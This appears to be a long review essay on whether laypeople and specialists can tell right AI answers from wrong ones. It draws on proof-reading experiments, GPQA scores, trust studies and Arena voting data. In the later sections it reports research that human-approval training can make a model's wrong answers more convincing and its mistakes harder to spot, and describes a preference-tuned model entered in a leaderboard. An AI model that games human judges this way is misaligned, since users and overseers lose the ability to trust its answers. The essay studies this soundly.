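Mathematicians' accounts of how they read proofs are not reliable. Several told Weber that they first skim a proof to get the overall idea and then go back for the details. Those in the Loughborough experiment were, on average, halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her recorded eye movements showed otherwise. The arguments were at most nine lines long, so there was perhaps little to skim. However, *Watching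 mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) later tracked mathematicians as they read whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming.

### Symbols, layout and explanations

Readers who concentrate on formulas may be impressed by meaningless ones. Inglis and Alcock cite an experiment by Lulu Healy and Celia Hoyles in which school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best mark from their teacher even when the algebra was nonsense. This is evidence of what the students thought teachers reward, which may differ from what the students themselves found convincing. Inglis and Alcock also discuss findings by other researchers that some people expect a geometry proof to have two columns, and that primary and secondary school teachers often accept invalid arguments. Even correct notation can get in the way of understanding. Magnus Österholm found that undergraduates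 understood an introduction to group theory better when it was written in words than when it mixed words and symbols.

Some misjudgments, though, have causes other than being impressed by symbols. Fourteen of the 18 students at Loughborough rejected the argument with the missing step, which is nearly all symbols, compared with 7 of the 12 mathematicians. The mathematicians may have been more lenient because they could fill the gap. Since 3 is prime, it can divide a product only if it divides one of the factors. According to Selden and Selden, filling the gap amounts to proving the theorem.

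There is also evidence that readers can learn to do better. Michelene Chi and colleagues found that the physics students who solved the most problems had explained their textbook to themselves as they read, adding connections that the author had left out. Chi's group then asked school students to explain a biology text to themselves, and these students learned more than others who read it twice. Shaaron Ainsworth and Sarah Burcham found that a few pages of training in the technique raised scores on a comprehension test by 30%. Inglis and Alcock suggest similar training for proofs, since the mathematicians they studied seemed to ask why each line follows. But the texts in these experiments were correct, so the experiments did not test whether readers who are good at finding connections in a correct explanation would also invent them for a wrong one.

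### When specialists disagree

The mathematicians at Loughborough disagreed about half of the arguments. Five of the 12 rejected the correct proof about multiples of 3, and one of them complained that the author had most of the ingredients but had put them in the wrong order. Weber had earlier shown the Seldens' four arguments to eight mathematicians. They were unanimous about only two, but at most two people dissented on each of the others.

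The argument that split the group evenly was about the integral of 1/x. Students learn that the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) plus a constant, except when k = −1, where the formula would divide by zero. The author of the argument chooses the constant so that the integral becomes

(xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

and shows that this tends to ln x, the natural logarithm, as k approaches −1. The integral of 1/x must therefore be ln x plus a constant. Nobody doubts the conclusion, and anyone with a calculator can test the limit: for x = 2 and k = −0.99 the expression is about 0.696, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

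The mathematicians questioned how much the author had left unsaid. One pointed out that textbooks often define the logarithm as this integral and derive the properties of e from it, so using those properties to find the integral may be circular. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had a lot of assumptions "under the hood". The argument has another gap at the end, where the author assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. The same step gives a wrong answer for the functions n x (1 − x²)ⁿ. It works here because on any interval from 1 to a fixed x the curves xᵏ come close to 1/x everywhere at once, but the author doesn't explain this.

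Twelve people are too few to show how common such disagreement is. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to evaluate one argument from undergraduate calculus, and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the argument than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds after reading a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, which suggests that they had not just overlooked a mistake. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today have no single standard of validity.

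This conclusion may go too far. Giaquinto (2016), a philosopher of mathematics, argued that the data do not rule out an objective standard of proof. People can share a standard and still apply it differently, for example if they assume different readers and so disagree about what the author may take for granted. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the proofs of ordinary kinds were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that many colleagues might not share their view. Disagreement was also limited in the other experiments, and none of the 12 mathematicians at Loughborough accepted any of the arguments with clear mistakes.

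Differences in strictness can still distort a measurement of progress. Suppose two specialists never accept a wrong answer, but one accepts 90% of correct answers and the other, who wants every step spelled out, accepts 50%. If a model is right 60% of the time, the lenient specialist will accept 54% of its answers and the strict one 30%. Either specialist can detect improvement alone, but comparing the strict specialist's verdicts on an old model with the lenient one's verdicts on a new model may show a large improvement where there was none.

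### From student proofs to AI answers

These experiments support the judging claim for one kind of task, deciding whether a short argument is valid from the argument alone. They also show that the claim can hold for people with considerable training. The Loughborough students had earned top grades at school and completed two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra, so they knew far more mathematics than most chatbot users. If a model improved from 40% correct to 60%, a judge with the students' acceptance rates would accept only about 2% more of its answers, while a judge with the mathematicians' rates would accept about 12% more. The exact figures are based on very few arguments, but the gap between the groups is wide.

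Chatbot users are likely to be less critical than the students were. The experimenters told the students that the arguments might be wrong and that other students had written most of them. Selden and Selden note that students normally assume a proof from a textbook or a teacher is correct, and read it to understand it. Someone who asks a chatbot for an explanation usually reads for the same purpose. The arguments also contained careless writing, such as a letter that stood for two different numbers in one equation, and this made some students suspicious. A model that writes cleaner prose gives readers fewer such clues. The argument for the converse was the tidiest of the clearly wrong ones in the Seldens' set, and as many students at Loughborough accepted it as accepted the correct proof.

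In other respects the participants had a harder task than most users. They could not look anything up or ask a colleague, and they knew nothing about the authors' past work. Testing the conclusions would not have helped, because all the theorems were true and only the arguments were in doubt. Users often need only the conclusion, so a bad argument for a true conclusion does not harm them unless they rely on the argument for something else. They can also take their time and ask questions, as the Seldens' students did with some success. But those students were talking to a mathematician who knew which arguments were sound and was careful not to mislead them. Users who ask follow-up questions of the model that wrote the answer can't be sure that it knows which arguments are sound or that it won't mislead them.

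## Experiments with AI answers and graduate-level questions

The "Google-proof" science questions in Lovely's essay come from GPQA, which David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released in 2023. It contains several hundred graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates answer 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside the field answer 34% correctly, even with access to the web. This gap is weaker support than it appears for the claim that people need expertise to judge expert-level answers, because the participants answered the questions themselves instead of judging someone else's answers.

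### What the GPQA scores measure

Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The non-specialists, with a search engine, scored 34%, only a little better than guessing. If people either know an answer or guess, a score of 34% means they know about 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% means they know about 53%.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, included GPQA in a study of their own and print two graduate-level examples. One concerns a beam of light inside a piece of glass that is itself moving towards an observer at speed v, in the same direction as the beam. If the glass has refractive index n and the speed of light in empty space is 1, how fast does the light travel for the observer? The options are (1 + nv)/(n + v), (1 − nv)/(n + v), 1 and (1 + nv)/(n − v). A physicist combines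 the speeds 1/n and v by the rule of special relativity, which gives

(1/n + v)/(1 + v/n),

and multiplies top and bottom by n to get the first option.

Someone who doesn't know the rule can still find the answer by trying special cases. If n = 1, the glass is no different from empty space, where light has speed 1 for every observer. The second and fourth options don't give 1 in that case, so they must be wrong. If v = 0, the glass is at rest and the light travels at 1/n, which rules out the third. This takes some school physics and the idea of trying special cases, but no training in relativity.

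The other example asks for the missing reagents in a reaction that turns an acid into an azide and then into an amine. It has no numbers to try, but a careful reader may rule out the option that starts with phosphorus pentachloride, because an azide contains nitrogen and that reagent doesn't. Choosing among the remaining three requires knowing what each reagent does. Zhou and colleagues rate both questions on a scale that estimates the percentage of people who would fail them. The glass question scores about 72 and the reagent question almost 100.

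A question can be hard to answer but easy to judge. Another item in the same study, which scores 97 on the scale, asks for the English word hidden in "elmtweoascnednkg". Anyone told that the word is "acknowledgements" can check the letters in half a minute. Graduate science questions are rarely so easy to check, though the one about the glass comes close. A judge may also accept an answer they would never have picked alone because it comes with a fluent explanation.

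The GPQA scores give a baseline for a judge who ignores the model's explanations. Suppose the judge works out an answer and accepts the model's answer only if the two match. The judge then accepts correct answers at a rate h equal to the judge's own accuracy, a, and accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's and spread evenly over the three wrong options, this happens with probability f = (1 − a)/3. Discrimination, h − f, is then 0.12 for a non-specialist who scores 34% (h = 0.34, f = 0.22) and 0.53 for a specialist who scores 65%. A judge who reads the explanations can do better or worse than this.

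AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen partly because non-specialists had failed on them. The gap between specialists and non-specialists on Diamond therefore overstates the gap on graduate-level science in general. Choosing questions this way lowers the non-specialists' score even if the chosen questions are no harder than the rest. Suppose three non-specialists each have a 34% chance of getting any question right, and only the questions that at most one of them got right are kept. Those three score 20% on the kept questions, although three new non-specialists would still score 34%. Estimates for specialists also vary. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* quotes 69.7% beside its results for Diamond.

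Scores on Diamond have risen steeply since mid-2023, when even the best model did little better than guessing. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute measured 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65.2% for GPT-5.1. Gemini took 70 minutes over the whole test and GPT-5.1 took two, so they may have done very different amounts of reasoning. By September 2026 three models had reached about 95%, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis's list with 96.3%. A reader who could answer almost none of the questions can see from these scores that models have overtaken the specialists, because the answers are scored against a key, which the experiments below withheld.

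### Confidence in answers from chatbots

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 adults in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each participant read 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation. Some groups got trivia questions, and the others got multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, mostly on subjects they had never studied. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the selection included many questions on which they were unsure.

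Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a judge gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models. For a judge who only says yes or no, the AUC equals (1 + h − f)/2, where h is the share of correct answers the judge accepts and f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. An AUC of 0.59 is therefore comparable to a discrimination (h − f) of 0.18.

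The groups with multiple-choice questions also chose their own answer after seeing the model's, which allows a rough estimate of h and f. Of every 1,000 model answers, about 495 were right and 505 wrong. Participants kept 820 (82%) and replaced 180. Of the 180 they replaced, 70 (39%) had been right and 110 wrong. So participants kept 425 of the 495 right answers (86%) and 395 of the 505 wrong ones (78%), a discrimination of only 0.08. Keeping an answer is not quite the same as believing it, because someone who doubts an answer may not have a better one. Only 33% of the replacements were right, so participants would have done slightly better by keeping every model answer.

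A further experiment varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident in an answer when it came with a long explanation, less confident with a short one, and least confident when the model stated only how sure it was. The added text raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, and they told the two apart no better with long explanations (an AUC of 0.54) than with only the model's stated confidence (0.57).

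A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which chatbots do not normally display. These probabilities were a better guide to accuracy than the text people were shown, and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues then selected cases in which the wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") happened to match the model's probability. In those cases people were better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, although the answers they chose themselves were no more accurate. The wording helped them as indirect evidence, regardless of the quality of the reasons that came with it, some of which were worthless. For example, when prompted to sound unsure about a correct answer on two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

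Participants in this study could not question the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people talked with an unreliable chatbot before they answered. The pairs could do better than either the person or the model alone, but they were poor at estimating how often they were right. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a similar weakness in people who checked factual claims with the help of AI explanations or retrieved passages. Their average confidence on the claims they got wrong was still above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

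### Medical answers

People ask chatbots about their health without being able to check the answers, and a mistake can hurt them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a website where doctors reply. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. GPT-3's reply sounds cautious, and a patient has no obvious way to tell that it doesn't address the actual problem.

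Four physicians rated each of GPT-3's answers as accurate, perhaps accurate or inaccurate, and from these ratings Shekar and colleagues classed 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. If we treat high-accuracy answers as right and low-accuracy ones as wrong, h is 0.95, f is 0.87 and discrimination is again 0.08. Participants also said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the high-accuracy advice (3.85 against 4.00 on a five-point scale). The answers were all about the same length, so length does not explain why people accepted so many of them.

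The two classes correspond only roughly to right and wrong. An answer could count as low in accuracy without any physician calling it wrong, for example if three called it perhaps accurate and the fourth called it accurate. The physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers. Shekar and colleagues later asked six other physicians to rate answers without knowing the source. These physicians found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors, whereas physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers lower. Some of the answers that the public was supposed to reject may therefore have been acceptable. The 0.87 measures how often people accept doubtful advice, which is less alarming than accepting false advice.

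The participants only imagined being patients, but real patients can be as trusting. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients called ChatGPT's answers trustworthy in every case. The experts gave one group of answers an average of 3.7 for accuracy and the other two groups 4.3, a difference that the patients' uniform judgments couldn't show.

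### Harder questions and the same trust

People who can't check an answer should at least be more suspicious of it when the question is hard. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they are by asking people recruited online, most of them without special expertise, to mark models' answers as correct, incorrect or evasive, or to say they were unsure. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The science questions ranged from everyday facts to GPQA.

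The models made more mistakes as the questions got harder, but people did not reject more of their answers, even though they could tell which questions were hard. Zhou and colleagues considered the models safe to use only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where answers are simple to check and people caught enough of the mistakes.

The accepted share is f + p(h − f), so it should fall on hard questions, where p is lower. If people accept as many answers on hard questions as on easy ones, then either they can barely tell right answers from wrong ones or f rises with difficulty. In both cases, a user would have trouble noticing when a question is too hard for the model.

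Early models often gave no usable answer to a hard question, which anyone can recognize as a failure. In later models, which had more computing power and more training on human feedback, plausible wrong answers mostly replaced these failures, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. Laypeople may therefore have found mistakes easier to spot in 2020 than in 2023. The study stops with the GPT-4 of June 2023 and includes no reasoning models, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

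### Judges with some training

Most of the participants so far knew little about the subjects of the answers. *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) compared how physics students and members of their faculty evaluated the same answers. The 102 students, most of them in their first year, rated four answers to each of three mechanics questions. All the answers were labeled "ChatGPT", but the researchers had written one of the four as a model solution. The other three came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and were all wrong, incomplete or misleading.

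The easiest question, on rolling motion, repeated an exercise from a few weeks earlier. Students gave the real solution 4.0 out of 5 for scientific accuracy and clearly preferred it to the others. They did the same with a question on waves, which asked them to apply something they had recently learned.

The hardest question was about scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water. Someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon, and the scraps gather in the middle. This happens because friction slows the water near the bottom. The faster water above is pushed outwards more strongly, so it moves towards the wall, sinks along it, and returns along the bottom to the center, carrying the scraps with it. One of ChatGPT's answers was that the stirring creates a current that lifts the scraps, that they sink again because they are heavier than water, and that they come to rest in the middle through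 a "natural balancing of the currents". This gives no reason why they should end up in the middle and not at the edge. Yet students rated it almost as highly as the real solution. (The paper's abstract says they rated it just as good, but the detailed results show a small, statistically significant difference in perceived accuracy.)

The faculty members rated ChatGPT's answers lower than the students did on all three questions. On the two familiar questions, students who expected to do well in an exam judged more like the faculty than students who did not. On the unfamiliar third question, about the paper scraps, this expectation made no difference. Since the same students rated all the answers, differences between people can't explain why they did worse on that question. The students could judge answers within roughly what they had been taught, but not beyond it. ChatGPT's answers to the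 third question may also have been more convincing, and three questions are too few to rule this out.

Having taken a course is not always enough, though. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had studied digital logic to compare answers by GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku to ten course problems. One problem was to find the order in which a given small circuit counts. Because of the circuit's unusual wiring, the official answer is 0, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4 and back to 0. Two of the models answered 0 to 7 and the third 0 to 5, as textbook circuits tend to count. A student could have refuted all three answers by working out a single step, since the circuit goes from 0 to 6, not to 1.

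None of the models matched the official solution to any of the first seven problems, yet 68% of the students' judgments on them named a wrong answer as correct. The share of wrong answers that students accepted is between 34% and 68%, because they looked at two answers at a time and could choose one, both or neither. They also picked which pair to compare and knew which model had written each answer, so brand reputation may have swayed them. The marking was also strict. On two problems the models designed circuits that worked but broke a wiring rule in the question, so students who accepted these were only partly mistaken.

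People who can pick the better of two answers can still miss the mistakes in them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator compared 70 answers about drug treatment from physicians with 70 from a chatbot. The beginner preferred the physician's answer in 69 cases, the advanced evaluator in 68 and the expert in 70, so the beginner was almost as good as the expert at picking the better answer. But the beginner found factual errors in 32 of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 23 and the expert in 39, and they often disagreed about which answers contained errors. There was only one evaluator at each level, so the order of these numbers is weak evidence of how expertise affects the ability to find errors. And if the physicians wrote in a recognizable style, the evaluators may have needed very little medical knowledge to prefer their answers.

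Another experiment comes closer to testing how people judge derivations. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 university students judge AI answers to competition mathematics problems, at about the level of contests for strong American high-school students. The students had three to four minutes for each problem and were not allowed scratch paper, a calculator or a search engine. Sometimes they saw only the final answer, and sometimes they also saw the model's full working. They judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. Half of the answers were wrong, so discrimination is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives about 0.67 without the working and 0.62 with it. Each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the difference could easily be chance.

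The students did so much better than the participants in the other experiments partly because Zhu and colleagues admitted only those who passed a test, in which they judged AI answers to similar problems and found the step where each wrong one failed. They also earned more money for more accurate judgments. Since they could judge an answer without the working in a few minutes in their heads, many of them could probably have solved the problems themselves, so the model's working gave them little that they could not work out alone.

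### Acceptance rates compared

The table gives the rates that can be computed from these experiments. The rates for Steyvers and colleagues are estimated from how often participants replaced an answer, and those for Shekar and colleagues count low-accuracy answers as wrong.

| Experiment | Judges | Answers | h | f | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Adults, mostly untrained | Multiple choice, school to professional level | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
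| Shekar and colleagues | Adults, mostly untrained | Medical advice | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Thota and colleagues | Students who had taken the course | Digital logic | not known | 0.34 to 0.68 | not known |
| Zhu and colleagues | Students who had passed a test | Competition mathematics, answer only | not known | not known | 0.67 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Students who had passed a test | Competition mathematics, with working | not known | not known | 0.62 |

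The untrained adults scored close to the Loughborough students who read short proofs by other students (0.09). But the Loughborough students rejected many correct arguments, while the untrained adults accepted nearly every chatbot answer they read, perhaps because those answers were smoother.

The students in the mathematics experiment judged about as well as the research mathematicians at Loughborough (0.58). They were undergraduates, but the problems were well within their reach. Across these experiments, judging well seems to depend more on how close the question is to what the judge knows than on the judge's general education. The comparison is loose because the models, the subjects and the share of wrong answers all differed, and the people in the mathematics experiment had a financial reason to be careful.

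### Whether better models make less visible mistakes

All these rates are for particular models, most of them old. If newer models' mistakes are harder to spot, f will be higher today. Zhu and colleagues studied this with small AI models as judges, because collecting many human judgments takes too long. They compared answers from seven models in mathematics and general knowledge. The more accurate a model was, the worse the judges tended to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, mainly because they missed more of the wrong ones.

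The same thing happened within a single model at different stages of its training. Some of Tulu 3.1's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems had looked correct to the judges when they saw the answer alone. When they also saw the working, they caught 72% of these errors from the version before a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and 60% from the version after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training made all the explanations more fluent and so removed clues to the mistakes.

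Another possible reason is that a stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on harder questions, where any judge would miss more of them. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by separating the answers that are easy to judge without an explanation from those that are not, but two groups measure difficulty only coarsely. The AI judges are also imperfect substitutes for people. On the competition problems, their agreement with the students was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

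*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing to human judges. The qualities people approve of are often poor signs of accuracy. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and this let factual errors through.

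Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting the explanations in a more professional, more structured or simpler style did not consistently improve the AI judges' verdicts. In mathematics, it did help to compare an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and rewrite the explanation in light of any conflicts. Even a reader who doesn't understand the problem can treat disagreement among the attempts as a warning sign.

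### Research-level derivations

None of these experiments had laypeople judge a research-level derivation, the case the invisibility claim is mainly about. Zhou and colleagues had mostly untrained people judge answers to science questions, some at graduate level, but the questions were multiple-choice and had known answers. The mathematics experiment used derivations at the level of a school competition, and its judges were good at such problems.

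A direct test of people without training might not add much. They hardly discriminate between right and wrong answers to questions far below research level, and discrimination can't fall much below zero unless people prefer wrong answers. It is less clear how well people with some training would judge, such as a chemist reading a derivation in physics or a mathematician reading a proof from a neighboring field. The first-year physicists went from judging well to judging poorly within three questions on mechanics. If specialists' judgment worsens as quickly outside their own fields, then almost everyone is in a layperson's position when judging new research.

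It is uncertain how much a real user's extra time and tools would help. A simple test can sometimes achieve a lot, as the moving glass shows, but non-specialists with web access scored 34% on GPQA, which suggests that such tests are often unavailable or hard to think of.

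## What user votes and ratings can register

A user who can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones is a poor judge of any single answer, but AI companies and websites add up millions of users' judgments. Differences too small for any one user to notice may show up in the totals. Wildeford's remark about voters who can't tell a good model from a great one is about such totals.

### Approval rates

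If users give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the approval rate is the accepted share from earlier, ph + (1 − p)f, which rises by h − f times any gain in accuracy. The table compares an old model that is right 30% of the time with a new one that is right 80% of the time. Its acceptance rates are invented for illustration, though the weak judges resemble the untrained adults in the experiments with chatbot answers.

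| Judges | h | f | Approval of the old model | Approval of the new model | Ratings needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.85 | 0.80 | 81.5% | 84.0% | about 3,580 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.15 | 39.0% | 79.0% | about 20 |

The last column gives the number of ratings per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The developer of a popular chatbot can easily collect 3,580 ratings and so could detect the improvement even with weak judges.

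The developer could not tell what caused the rise, though. Suppose the new model is still right only 30% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so that f rises from 0.80 to 0.90. The weak judges' approval rises 7 points, to 88.5%, whereas the real improvement raised it by only 2.5. If the developer then raised the model's accuracy to 80%, approval would fall to 86%, because these judges now accept wrong answers more often than right ones. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the problem isn't random error.

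### Votes between two answers

People who approve of almost everything can still say which of two answers they prefer. LMArena, the site whose voters Wildeford criticized, collects these preferences. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities opened it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two models' answers side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad".

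Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how they turn the votes into a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model m a strength ξₘ and assumes that model a beats model b with probability

1/(1 + exp(ξ_b − ξ_a)).

The site calculates the model strengths that best fit all the votes. People usually report them on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If model A wins 80% of its votes against B, the odds are four to one and the lead is about 241 points. If B has the same lead over C, A should beat C at sixteen to one, or 94% of the time, even if no visitor ever compared the two. This lets the site rank many models without testing every pair equally often.

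Now suppose that people who can judge the answers would prefer a new model to an old one 80% of the time, but that only 10% of voters can judge them and the rest vote at random. The new model wins

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 53%

of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 241 points to about 21. The direction of the difference survives, and about 2,200 votes are enough to detect it. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes in total. Random voters therefore make progress look much smaller than it is, but with enough votes they don't hide it.

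The other 90% may prefer whichever answer is longer or neater instead of voting at random. If the old model has the neater answers and these voters choose it 55% of the time, the new model gets only 48.5% of all votes and ranks lower. The order reverses whenever they choose the old model more than about 53% of the time. These numbers are also only illustrations, but they give a reason to check the data for signs that voters reward qualities they could mistake for accuracy.

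### Agreement with more careful judges

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having graduate students at Berkeley judge some of the same answers. The researchers drew 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, a much weaker model, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not know which model wrote which answer and spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with a search engine. The crowd agreed with a student in 73% to 83% of battles, and two students agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between students to prompts that have no correct answer. They think the crowd agreed with the students less often mainly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

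These figures look better than they are, because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama, the crowd preferred it 81.2% of the time and one of the students 89.4% of the time. Two people who chose it at those rates without reading anything would agree in

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75%

of battles, and the crowd and this student actually agreed in 72.8%. (The calculation ignores ties, so it is only rough.) In the other three comparisons between the crowd and a student, agreement was 5 to 12 points above this baseline. The students did not always do much better with each other: in the battles with GPT-3.5 they were only 4 points above it.

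So the crowd's vote on an individual pair of answers was a weak guide to a more careful reader's judgment, but the crowd still picked the right model overall. Its votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 254 Elo points ahead of Llama, while the students' verdicts imply a lead of 329 to 370. GPT-4 Turbo's lead over GPT-3.5 was about 203 points by the crowd's votes and 269 to 370 by the students' verdicts. The crowd's gaps were smaller, as they would be if some votes were random, but much larger than if 90% of voters had been guessing.

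This is evidence against a strong version of Wildeford's claim, at least for 2023. It is weaker evidence about expert-level answers. The students were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and most of the questions were probably not very technical. GPT-4 Turbo was also far better than both rivals, and comparing two excellent models would be a harder test.

### Length, layout and facts

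In August 2024 the site's operators published a correction for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang write in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that they had wondered why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They added the differences in style between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation, treating length, headings, bold type and lists as players with their own strengths. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520.

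Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. As in the calculation above, preferences about presentation had been strong enough to change the order of well-known models.

The correction can't fully separate style from quality. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer than one that states only the result, and it may also be better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could mistake the effect of step-by-step explanation for an effect of length. Measuring how much voters care about length itself would require an experiment that varied the length of answers at random.

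Developers can also train a model to suit voters' tastes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's ranking that it had customized for human preference. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it announced a change to its own policies (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). The ordinary version of Maverick later ranked significantly lower, according to The Decoder. The first score was therefore a misleading measure of the model Meta was offering to the public.

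Since July 2026 Arena has measured errors more directly, through a ranking for factual accuracy. When announcing it, Arena acknowledged that votes may not always reflect accuracy, because checking claims by hand is laborious. It had AI search agents check over two million claims from about 170,000 battles, excluding opinions and claims that couldn't be verified on the web. In the text battles, 87% of the claims were true, and the average answer contained five claims. If the false claims were distributed at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.50. False claims probably cluster in some answers, which would make the share lower.

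Across models, popularity with voters had a weak positive correlation with factual accuracy, and Arena describes the two as "largely orthogonal". Nearly every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's leading models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

This resembles the calculation in which approval rises while accuracy stays the same. But voters were choosing the answer they found more useful, which is not always the one with the fewest errors, since a model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of a long, helpful answer that is 90% true and a very short one that is entirely true, and most people would prefer the long one. The check also covers only facts on the web, so it would miss a bad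 step in an original derivation. Arena offers a ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%, but users have to switch it on.

### Harder questions

The gap between two models can also appear larger or smaller depending on the questions. Chiang and colleagues gave 30 prompts on each of several topics to GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and had another AI model compare the answers. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% of those on movie recommendations.

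LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes a separate ranking for difficult questions, which the site introduced in November 2025. A language model reads each prompt and estimates whether it reflects an expert's knowledge and reasoning. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. LMArena then compared the scores of the top 30 models in each ranking, using the same number of votes for both. The scores spanned 56 points for all prompts and 84 for expert prompts, so the best model would beat the thirtieth 58% of the time on prompts in general and 62% of the time on expert prompts.

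Some models that were nearly tied in the general ranking were far apart on expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that in December 2025, Grok 4.1 scored 1465 overall and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, but on expert prompts Claude led by 1545 to 1440, enough to win about 65% of votes between the two. Reasoning models typically scored higher on expert prompts than overall, by a median of 15 points, while other models scored lower by a median of 9. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception, since it gained more without its reasoning mode than with it.

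LMArena explains the larger gaps by saying that experts expect more from models, but nobody checked whether the voters were experts. One of the prompts that the system classed as expert asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist. An economics student who had never understood the theorem could easily have asked this without being able to judge the proof. The gaps may also be larger because hard questions produce more obvious failures, which ordinary voters can see too, and the votes can't be used to distinguish this effect from better judging.

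### When researchers vote

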